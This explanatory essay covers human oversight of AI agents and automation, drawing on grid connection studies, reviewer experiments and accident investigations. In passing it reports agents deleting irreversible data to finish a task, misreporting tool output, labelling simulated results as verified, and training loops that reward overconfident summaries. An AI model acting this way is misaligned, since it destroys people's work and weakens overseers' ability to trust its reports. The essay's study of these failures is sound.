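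When better software makes errors rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them, though the total number missed can still fall. Suppose the miss rates from the 2005 experiment applied to connection studies. If 100 in every 1,000 studies contained an error, reviewers would catch 84 and miss 16. If a better agent cut the number of faulty studies to 10, reviewers would catch 7 and miss 3. The grid would be safer, but most of the improvement would come from the software, and reviewers would read 1,000 studies to find 7 errors. A manager who assumed they still caught 84% of errors would overestimate the protection they provide.

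Some kinds of error can also be rarer than the overall error rate suggests. An article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Reviewers of an agent's work may similarly learn to spot its common mistakes, such as missing units, but still pass a study based on the wrong year's network model because they have never seen that mistake.

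### Loss of awareness

Even an attentive person may not understand a process they only watch. Operators who monitor automation can lose situation awareness, which means perceiving the state of a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Losing this awareness and their skills can leave them slow to take over or unable to do so, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. Their role ranged from deciding without help to watching the system decide everything. Then the system failed and they had to continue alone. People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked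 without help, and their situation awareness was lower. They had perceived the basic information about as well but understood less of what it meant. These effects were smaller when people had shared the decisions with the system.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that people who monitor automation most likely lose understanding because they shift from active to passive processing. If so, giving a reviewer more information to read will not fully restore that understanding, because some of it comes from working through the decision. Later experiments have directly tested whether seeing an agent's steps helps.

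Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people had lower situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

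A contingency analysis that lists overloads leaves the response to the engineer, but an agent that runs a connection study and recommends approval has gone beyond analysis to proposing a decision. The recommendation at the end of an automated report therefore deserves particular care, even if the software has produced sound calculations for years. The experiments mostly measured what happens when a system visibly fails and a person must take over. When a defect is silent, the person has to notice the problem without a visible failure before they can respond.

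### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose both manual and mental skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using routine and unusual scenarios with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though they reported practising little. But they had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising an instrument failure.

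Work on connection studies is much more like this second group of tasks than like handling an aircraft. Engineers need to know which outage is likely to matter, what a normal voltage profile looks like and when a cost seems too high. If the pilots are a guide, engineers could stay fluent in the simulation software and still become worse at questioning its results.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648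 after it.

A drop of six percentage points is large, and these were experienced doctors doing their own job. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of it. It is also unclear from the figures whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits, such as by looking less actively when the usual highlights were absent. Either would matter to a hospital whose software was down for a day, though a change in habits is probably easier to reverse.

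### How far this applies to trained operators

Many of these experiments used students or online volunteers, who know little about the task and lose nothing if they get it wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined whether this matters in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Among studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, they counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is approximate because their list of nine includes one study twice and their breakdown adds up to ten, but the pattern is still informative.

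All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Of the ten that did find it, five used crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, and two gave people with relevant expertise a task unlike anything in their jobs. The other three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants having no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

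The evidence on loss of awareness is also mixed. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator and did not find the pattern that Onnasch and colleagues had reported. Professional operators work in teams, know their plant well and have procedures for abnormal conditions, and simple laboratory tasks reproduce little of this.

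So the 41% omission rate among Skitka's students is not a sound estimate for a control room or a grid planning team. Trained operators are probably much less likely to follow a recommendation that contradicts what they know. This fits what Koster saw at TenneT, where operators compared forecasts with live readings because they were responsible for the switching.

Expertise seems to protect people less against rare errors and disuse of their skills. Both the radiologists who missed 30% of cancers in the clinic and the Polish endoscopists were specialists doing their own work. Most studies of explanations ask for a decision on each case, which gives participants a reason to think every time. They do not reproduce the conditions of reviewing a hundredth report after the system got the first 99 right.

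An expert's protection also depends on the work staying within their field. A utility that used to send a connection study through several specialists might give the finished report to just one of them, who would review part of it as an expert and the rest as an educated outsider. The results from people working outside their own field may be the better guide to how well that reviewer would catch errors in the rest.

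### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this research to agents and reach the stronger conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer". Oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. People maintain these abilities by looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems, but an agent takes over that work. The overseer instead gets a stream of approval requests, and the agent produces intermediate material faster than anyone can read it. Approving becomes routine, so people become less able to oversee the agent the longer they do it.

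Mitchell and colleagues support this with studies of how people use AI now. Experienced software developers supervising coding agents trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have also described the work as dull and said they feel distant from the code they review. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. However, writing an essay with help is not oversight, and a difference in brain activity during a task does not establish a lasting loss of ability.

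Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. An alert reviewer may withhold approval from a doubtful plan, while a tired one may approve it because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts a tired reviewer's approval the same as an alert reviewer's, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next review shallower, and the resulting approvals go back into training. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever the developer rewards approval but wants well-examined, correct work.

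Suppose two versions of an agent write the solar farm's report. One notes on the first page that the plant's opening date falls on the model cutoff and asks the engineer to confirm the year. The other picks a year without mentioning the uncertainty. If engineers approve the second report faster and question it less, a developer who trains on those signals will get more reports like it, including when the agent has picked the wrong year.

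Some parts of this argument have more evidence than others. Experiments have measured reduced checking, missed rare targets and slower takeover, and reasonable though not conclusive evidence suggests that skills decline with disuse. Researchers have also found that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, so training on approval would plausibly reward the wrong qualities. But the claim that overseeing agents for months makes a person worse at it is extrapolated mostly from people who used automation to do a task, not from people whose job was to review it. The complete feedback loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

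The loop also depends on how a company obtains its software. A grid operator's approvals can affect the model only if someone uses them for training. If the operator buys a fixed version and keeps its records private, its engineers can still become careless, but their carelessness will not change the model. The model might still have learned the same habits from other users' approvals.

One objection is that these difficulties may be temporary, because people could learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Organisations that redesign work around the difficulties could then be solving a problem that will pass. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Following a plan of many steps as it runs, they argue, is much harder than judging a web page.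 They add that reports of lapsing attention are already accumulating and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They cite a finding that training models to reason better also made them more prone to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned.

The reply about search engines is most convincing for agents that act immediately. It is weaker for planning studies, where an engineer can stop and evaluate a finished report much like any other document. The point about speed is also hard to settle, because newer agents may make fewer errors overall even if some kinds of error become more common.

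Another problem with the objection is that adaptation need not lead to better checking. People adapt to the feedback they get. Someone who trusts a bad search result often discovers the mistake within minutes, whereas an engineer who approves a study of the wrong grid year may not discover it until the plant is built, if at all. Meanwhile, every quick approval saves time. The developers who judged code by whether it passed its tests had also adapted to their agents, by finding a faster way to approve the code.

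## What is lost when a reviewer sees only the final result?

An engineer who sees only the final report of a connection study loses most of the evidence that could show the report is wrong. If they reject it, they often cannot tell what needs fixing, and after years of such reviews they may no longer know what the steps of a sound study look like. Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that people catch more errors when they can see the agents' steps, but only if they examine those steps properly.

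### Wrong assumptions and plausible numbers

Each step of a connection study relies on the output of the previous step without checking it, so neither the power flow nor the contingency analysis tests whether the inputs describe the right grid. In the earlier example, an agent adds a solar farm to the 2024 network model instead of the 2025 one. If only the 2025 model includes a second solar farm due to join the same line, the line might carry 78% of its rated load after the worst outage in the 2024 model and 104% in the 2025 one. An engineer who reads 78% has no reason to question it, because many healthy lines carry that much. The name of the model file would reveal the mistake, but a summary report might leave it out.

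Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people look for the first mistake in 2,518 AI agent runs in programming, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the programming and computer-use runs that failed, the last step looked correct on its own. Programming agents often solved the task despite a mistake, because a failing test or an error message exposed it. A grid solver gives a similar warning when a case has no solution, but it gives none when it solves a case for the wrong year.

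The problem predates agents. After several grid disturbances, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, analysed the computer models of the solar, wind and battery plants affected. Its *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* found that the models supplied for connection studies had not reflected how the plants really behaved. MRO, a regional organisation that oversees grid reliability, reports that such plants unexpectedly lost nearly 15,000 megawatts of output in ten disturbances since 2016, and names inadequate modelling and insufficient study practices as the two main factors.

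About a quarter of the plants covered by NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Performance Issues Public Report 2023* (2023) use a protection setting that makes them more likely to disconnect during an ordinary grid fault. The usual simulation models leave this protection out, so a connection study would not reveal the risk and could pass with nothing visibly wrong.

Seeing the intermediate results would not necessarily have helped, because the models could look fine and still be wrong. According to slides published by ESIG, the Energy Systems Integration Group, some quality tests do not check accuracy, which encourages developers to supply models that "look good" but do not match the equipment. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to compare the model with something outside the chain, such as the settings on the installed equipment.

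### Errors that cancel out

Two errors can offset each other in one result and still affect the next. Suppose a town gets its power from one line and a local power station. The town uses 120 megawatts and the station produces 50, so the line carries 70. An agent underestimates demand at 90 megawatts and generation at 22, and so computes a flow of 68. An engineer who compares this with the metered 70 would probably conclude that the agent's calculation is sound.

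The contingency analysis then removes the power station, so the line has to carry everything the town uses. The study's figure for this is 90 megawatts, within the line's limit of 100, so the report lists no overload. The true figure is 120. The engineer's one check against real data also found no problem. Someone who looked at demand and generation separately could have noticed that both were too low. Cost estimates can hide errors in the same way, for example if an agent leaves out a transformer and overprices a line by a similar amount.

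The final result can also hide doubts about earlier steps. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows how uncertain it was. For example, a demand forecast marked as provisional might be entered into a power flow calculation as a single number, and the result reported as a line loading with two decimal places. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens, but a chain of calculations could plausibly have this effect because most solvers take only numbers as input, without the reservations attached to them.

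The final result can be right even when the work that produced it did damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the evaluation scored the run as solved. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across all runs, three quarters of them irreversible. A planning agent might similarly alter a shared network model to make its own case solve. The engineer reviewing that study could find the report sound, and the next team would start from a corrupted model.

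### A rejection without a cause

Suppose the engineer does suspect a problem because the reinforcement cost looks far too high. The agent may have picked the wrong network model or assumed too much generation nearby. It may have charged the solar farm for an overload that already existed, or chosen an expensive transformer. Each error needs a different correction, and the engineer cannot tell from the total which one to make.

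Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The earliest mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. The same symptom had different origins. In 44 runs an agent wrongly verified a result, and the error began with a poor decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a faulty brief in two.

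Sending the work back does not solve this. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to the point just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. The systems responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but never fully removed the error. An engineer who asks for a connection study to be redone may therefore get back the same wrong assumption with slightly different figures.

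These findings warrant some caution because an AI model did the tracing, and Wang and colleagues have not yet compared its records with those of human annotators using the same protocol. In runs where other people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed it within one step of their mark 59% of the time.

People also struggle to find the first error, even when they have the full record. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. Participants who saw a wrong result usually went back to the start of the log and worked forward. In three of the eight attempts at a cooking game, they knew something had gone wrong but could not find where it started. They had seen the agent continue after its mistake and expected it to correct itself, so they overlooked the error.

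The most common error in that study was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In one travel booking, the log listed a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A list of completed steps is therefore a poor substitute for the intermediate results, because a log line such as "loaded 2025 summer model" does not establish which model the solver used.

### Forgetting what normal looks like

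Engineers learn what a study's intermediate results should look like by reading many studies. Suppose the voltage at one substation is usually 1% above nominal, but a new study puts it 4% below. This is within a 5% limit, so a summary would count it as acceptable. An engineer who has read that table for years would ask what had changed, and might discover that the agent had left out a piece of voltage-support equipment. A colleague who has read only final reports would have nothing to compare the number with.

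If this is right, an office cannot easily undo several years of reviewing only final results. It could reopen the intermediate results, but by then few of its staff might know how to read them. The loss of skill also reinforces itself, since reviewers who get less out of a table have less reason to open it.

The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from research on skills that people stop using, such as the study of Polish endoscopists. The experiments with agents described below are too short to test it. Some engineers would also keep their sense of normal values through other work, such as running their own studies or investigating faults.

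### An illustrative model of staged review

A simple model shows how much staged review could matter. Suppose a chain has n steps, and each goes wrong with probability p. A reviewer who looks at each step catches and corrects a fraction d of the errors there. A final review then catches a flawed study with probability f. The chance that a study is flawed and still gets approved is

(1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ)(1 − f).

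The term p(1 − d) is the chance that a step goes wrong and the reviewer misses the error. The chance that no step leaves a missed error is (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. The last factor is the chance that the final review misses it too.

The table uses illustrative values of a 2% chance of error per step and a final review that catches 30% of flawed studies. It includes an eight-step chain, which is about the length of the solar farm's study if the short-circuit and stability work counts as a separate step. It also includes a 30-step chain because agents often break work into many smaller actions.

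| Type of review | Share of errors caught at each step (d) | Flawed and approved, 8 steps | Flawed and approved, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-only | 0 | 10.4% | 31.8% |
| Staged, with careful examination | 0.7 | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Staged, mostly clicked through | 0.1 | 9.5% | 29.4% |

Careful staged review cuts the eight-step figure by more than two thirds. To match that, a review of only the final result would have to catch 78% of flawed studies instead of 30%. But if reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors at each step, staged review is barely better than reviewing only the final result, so showing people the steps helps only to the extent that they examine them.

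Staged review can even make things worse. Suppose reviewers click through the pauses without checking the work, and the final reviewer is less careful because colleagues appear to have checked everything already. If the final review then catches fewer than about 23% of flawed studies, the organisation approves more of them, each with eight signatures, than it would with end-only review.

The model leaves out the time that review takes, which is probably the main reason to avoid review. Zhou and colleagues built another model that includes this time and places checkpoints to minimise the expected time a person spends confirming, diagnosing and waiting for the agent to redo work. In a test with 48 people in a simulated environment, participants finished 13.54% sooner with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. An early check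 can save more time than it takes because the agent has less work to redo.

Their model assumes that anyone who checks a step always judges it correctly, which amounts to setting both d and f to 1. It also requires outputs to be clearly right or wrong. That suits an error such as using a grid model for the wrong year, but it works less well when planners have to decide how much of an overload to attribute to a new plant.

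### Where the assumption of independence fails

The formula treats errors at different steps as independent, but in practice one mistake tends to produce more. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in programming and 5.3% in computer use, compared with 40.4% and 58.1% after a wrong step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a manual reading of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. An estimated 20% to 48% of the failures resembled cases in which an agent's earlier errors led to later ones, though the paper describes judgments of single steps in such tasks as subjective.

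The end-only calculation still holds despite this clustering if p is the chance that a step goes wrong when no earlier step has, because one error is enough to spoil a study. But someone who estimates p by averaging over all steps would count errors caused by earlier ones as new, and so predict too many flawed studies.

The assumption does more harm when applied to the reviewer. In the formula, the reviewer has a fresh chance of d at every step, but an engineer who accepts the wrong grid year at the start will find that every later table agrees with it. A reviewer who is rushed at the first pause is also probably still rushed at the eighth.

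The errors that survive eight careful checks are likely to be the hardest to see, so the final review will catch fewer than 30% of them. If it caught none, the figure for careful staged review would rise from 3.3% to 4.7%, still less than half the figure for end-only review. The comparison therefore does not depend much on the 30% assumption.

Because later steps depend on earlier ones, an early mistake sometimes leaves signs in later results that can help a reviewer. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places in question as verified. A reviewer could have noticed this in the intermediate results but not in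 the final answer.

### People who could look and still missed the defect

How large d is in practice depends on what people do with the evidence they have. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. They described accepting plausible output without much evaluation, and checking less once a system had done well. Some did this deliberately when little was at stake, while others noticed only after something went wrong, such as finding that a cited article did not exist. One described long exchanges with an agent in which they mostly approved work or asked for fixes, without paying attention to how the work was done.

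The main experiment used 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed automatic tests in two, and passed the tests despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants could read, run and change the code, and could question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the automatic tests covered only basic functions.

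Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. They also had little sense of when they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants made at least one check beyond the mandatory tests. In 23 tasks, however, the checks were only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, participants investigated a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

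In one billing task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, and neither might another sensible test, such as a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. In a connection study, an engineer who reran the agent's own contingency list would learn only that the software's results are repeatable. The equivalent of the refund test might be to remove the new plant from the model and see whether the overloads blamed on it disappear.

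A decline in the thoroughness of review is therefore harder to measure than it might seem. A log of whether participants had done any additional checking would have shown that 92% did, but they resolved 39% of the defects. In the model above, a check contributes to d only if it could expose the error and the reviewer interprets it correctly.

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and their success with silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect when they found evidence of it. But the benefit of a visible failure may be brief. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat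 the result as suggestive.

### Judging the result with and without the steps

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when reviewers see less of an AI agent's work. They asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly, such as screening job applications or sorting news articles. The chat display showed the original request, a progress checklist and the final output. The workflow display also included a diagram of the completed steps, and participants could open each step to see its input and output. Each participant used both displays, on different tasks, in two or three sessions.

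People with the workflow display recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% for people with the chat display. They answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%, and judged the outcome correctly in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 of 23.

In the hardest task, an agent had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet and leave out those already there. It read the existing reviews but never used them to filter the new batch, so it added everything. None of the five people with the chat display noticed the error. Two of the six with the workflow display did, because the diagram had no connection between the step that read the old reviews and the step that wrote the new ones. The other four overlooked the missing connection.

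The workflow display helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. In the news task, the destinations of two groups of articles were mixed up in the request, and five of six people noticed this with the display, compared with one of six without it. The display helped less when the error was in a single piece of content. An agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe, and three of six people caught this with the display, compared with two of six without it.

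Participants who checked only the output judged correctly in one of ten sessions. In the two sessions where they checked only the workflow, both judgements were wrong. They did best when they compared sources, such as the request with the output or a rerun step with the final result, and were right in 17 of those 23 sessions. One participant wrongly accepted the job screening after counting three CVs and three spreadsheet rows and taking the match as a sign that it had worked.

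People saw these steps only after the agent had finished, so the experiment tested a better-informed final review, not staged review. In the illustrative model, this corresponds to raising f. The chat display's success rate of about 30% happens to match the value of f used above. Raising f to the workflow display's 65% would cut the share of eight-step studies that are flawed but still approved from 10.4% to 5.2%. If the results carried over, an organisation could get much of the benefit of staged review without interrupting the agent, although it would find errors later and have more work to redo.

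The comparison has a weakness because every run that participants judged contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The workflow display may have made people better at telling good work from bad, or it may partly have made them more suspicious. The reasons people gave and their greater recall of the steps suggest that they did understand more, but the experiment cannot show how many sound studies they would have rejected.

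### From office tasks to control rooms and planning offices

Both experiments were small, and the results for single tasks are especially weak evidence. In the customer-review task, the only two successes were both in the workflow group, which would happen about 27% of the time even if the display made no difference. The overall difference between the displays, across 46 sessions, is better evidence. In the programming experiment, the share of participants who resolved a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average of 39% could have been very different with another set of defects.

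Real reviewers will probably do worse in one respect, because they see errors less often than reviewers in the experiments did. In one experiment, two thirds of the programs were faulty at the start, and in the other, every run was. If a planner finds a serious error in only one of every fifty connection studies, the effects of rarity seen in radiology are likely to apply.

Expertise has the opposite effect. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that knowing the work matters more for a reviewer than knowing the tool, which fits the concern about losing a sense of normal values. An engineer who has run many connection studies by hand would probably do better than the participants, but someone who has only supervised an agent may not.

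The findings about structure and content also suggest that different offices need to see different things. A connection study has many steps that depend on earlier ones, and a reviewer could follow them to check, for example, whether the contingency analysis used the corrected power flow. In land-use planning, a typical mistake may be one misplaced boundary on a digital map. A diagram of how the software produced the map would be little help in finding it, but showing the original drawing next to the digital map would reveal it directly.

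The planning office and the control room differ most clearly in how much time a reviewer has. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programming tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Part of the difference is presumably the time it took to fix the code, but carefully checking even one short function evidently takes minutes. A planner with several days for a connection study has time to check every step that carefully. The Belgian planners testing ToOp may have less than 15 minutes for an entire switching arrangement.

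Control rooms get faster feedback. If an operator switches a substation and the forecast was wrong, the meters show unexpected line loadings soon afterwards. This feedback can reveal mistakes about the grid's current state, but not about what would happen after an outage. An operator who relies on a wrong contingency result will see normal readings until the outage occurs.

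## What have accidents shown about automated steps that nobody saw?

Unlike experiments, which can measure how often people miss an automated error, official accident investigations can show what happens when they miss one in a working control room. Three investigations, into failures at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on the Ohio power grid and at a railway control centre in Wales, reconstruct how an automated step failed while trained staff carried on as though it had worked.

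### Three Mile Island, 1979

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened automatically to let steam out of the top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Up to then the plant had responded normally.

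Five seconds later, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close. The control system cut the power that held it open, and a light on the control panel showed that the power was off, but the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change* (1979), found that the operators took the light to mean that the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, about 120,000 litres of water escaped through the valve and a drainage line, more than a third of what the cooling system could hold.

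The plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open about a year earlier, to help operators notice if it happened again. But the light showed only the signal to close, as the President's Commission noted, so it could not reveal a valve that failed to close.

A second reading, the water level in the pressuriser, also misled the operators, who used it to judge how much water the reactor had. As the pressure fell, water around the fuel began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control. So when emergency pumps started automatically and added about 3,800 litres a minute, an operator turned one off and cut the other to less than 380. The President's Commission concluded that the core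 would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left these pumps alone.

The crew stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m. by closing the block valve, a backup that can seal off the relief valve. Accounts differ on what prompted them. The reactor manufacturer's representative recalled asking by telephone, shortly after 6 a.m., whether the crew had closed the block valve. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, and also that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

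By then the damage had begun. The metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The President's Commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the unit could be repaired, but it never ran again. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, compared with 7.5 million that stayed in the reactor's cooling loop.

The President's Commission called mainly for changes in training, procedures and attitudes, because it considered the equipment good enough to have kept the accident minor. US regulators also began requiring control rooms to have a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed.

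### The Northeast blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003, two organisations that should have noticed the danger to the grid in northern Ohio had lost important software without realising it. FirstEnergy operated the network around Cleveland and Akron. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was supposed to watch a wider area and warn utilities of problems they had missed.

MISO's contingency analysis depended on its state estimator. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *How and Why the Blackout Began*, the estimator produced a poor result at about 12:15 because its model did not show that a line was out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and got good results by running it manually. He then forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. By the time someone noticed, about an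 hour and a half later, another line had failed. The model still counted that line as in service, so the estimator could not reach a solution and MISO could not tell which further outage would overload the grid.

FirstEnergy lost its alarms shortly after 14:14, when the alarm program stalled while processing one event and produced nothing more. The company could have set up its control system to raise an alarm if that program stopped, but had not.

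| Time | At FirstEnergy | At MISO |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | The state estimator gives a poor result |
| 13:07 | | Contingency analysis works when run by hand; automatic runs stay off |
| 13:31 | A large generating unit, Eastlake 5, shuts down | |
| 14:02 | | A line in southern Ohio fails, and the model still counts it as in service |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm or record of it | |
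| 14:40 | | Someone finds the automatic runs off; the estimator restarts but fails |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over | |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines fails after touching a tree, without an alarm | |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe it is repaired; the alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:09 | | An operator wrongly tells an engineer that the line in southern Ohio is in service |
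| 15:41 | | Contingency analysis works again when run by hand |
| 15:46 | Staff begin to realise that the system is in danger | Staff begin to realise the same |
| 16:04 | | The tools run automatically again |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | |

FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms. Their screens still received valid measurements, but operators rely on alarms to know which of many screens to look at. Pens on the wall charts drew a flat line at the last value they had received, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found no sign that anyone remarked on it. When other companies and FirstEnergy's own field staff called to report failing lines, the operators discounted the reports because they conflicted with what the operators saw in the control room.

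The alarms had not worked for an hour and 52 minutes when the cascade began, and MISO's tools had been largely out of service for nearly four hours. The blackout covered an area with about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The Task Force made 46 recommendations, with mandatory reliability rules at the top, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Until then, the industry had followed voluntary guidelines. Congress provided for mandatory rules in 2005.

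### The Cambrian Coast line, 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no trackside signals. A central computer sends each train permission to proceed and a speed limit by radio, and the driver reads the limit on a screen in the cab. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were in force on the approaches to level crossings, to give people enough time to see a train coming.

The central computer kept these temporary limits in memory that a restart erases. A second system was then supposed to reload them automatically from its own copy. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's rail accident investigators (RAIB), states that the part of the program responsible for reloading had stopped working, so when the central computer restarted at about 23:10 on 19 October, it came back without any of the seven limits.

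Before letting trains run, the signallers had to follow a procedure that compared the limits on their display with a printed list. But the same part of the program also supplied the display, so the display kept its data from before the restart. It showed every limit with a green flag, meaning that the limit was in force. The button for resuming service was active, although it should have stayed inactive if the computers disagreed. Normal service resumed at 23:19.

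Three trains ran over the line the next morning, and none of their drivers reported anything. At about 10:02 a fourth went through a 30 km/h limit at roughly 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the cab display. A technician then discovered that the speed limits had been lost. Trains could have run without them for nearly 11 hours, although none ran overnight. Nobody was hurt, but someone using a crossing would have had much less warning than they needed.

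RAIB explained why the signallers' check existed. Railway standards grade safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4. Speed supervision on this line had to meet level 4, which allows about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, but the system that reloaded the limits met only level 2. Its designers, at the company Ansaldo STS, made up the difference by having a person check the display.

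A simple formula shows what this required. Let p be the chance that reloading fails after a restart, c the chance that the display then hides the failure, and m the chance that a signaller overlooks a discrepancy that is visible. The chance that trains run without their limits is

p(c + (1 − c)m).

In an invented example, reloading fails after one restart in 1,000 and signallers miss 5% of visible discrepancies. If the display never hides a failure, c is 0 and trains run without limits after one restart in 20,000. If one fault always disables both the reloading and the display, c is 1 and trains run without limits after one restart in 1,000. In that case m drops out of the formula, so the signallers' attentiveness makes no difference.

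The written requirements did not include a separate data route for the display, so RAIB thinks the software team in Spain probably never knew that one was needed. An independent assessor and Network Rail, which owns the line, reviewed the safety documents without noticing the omission.

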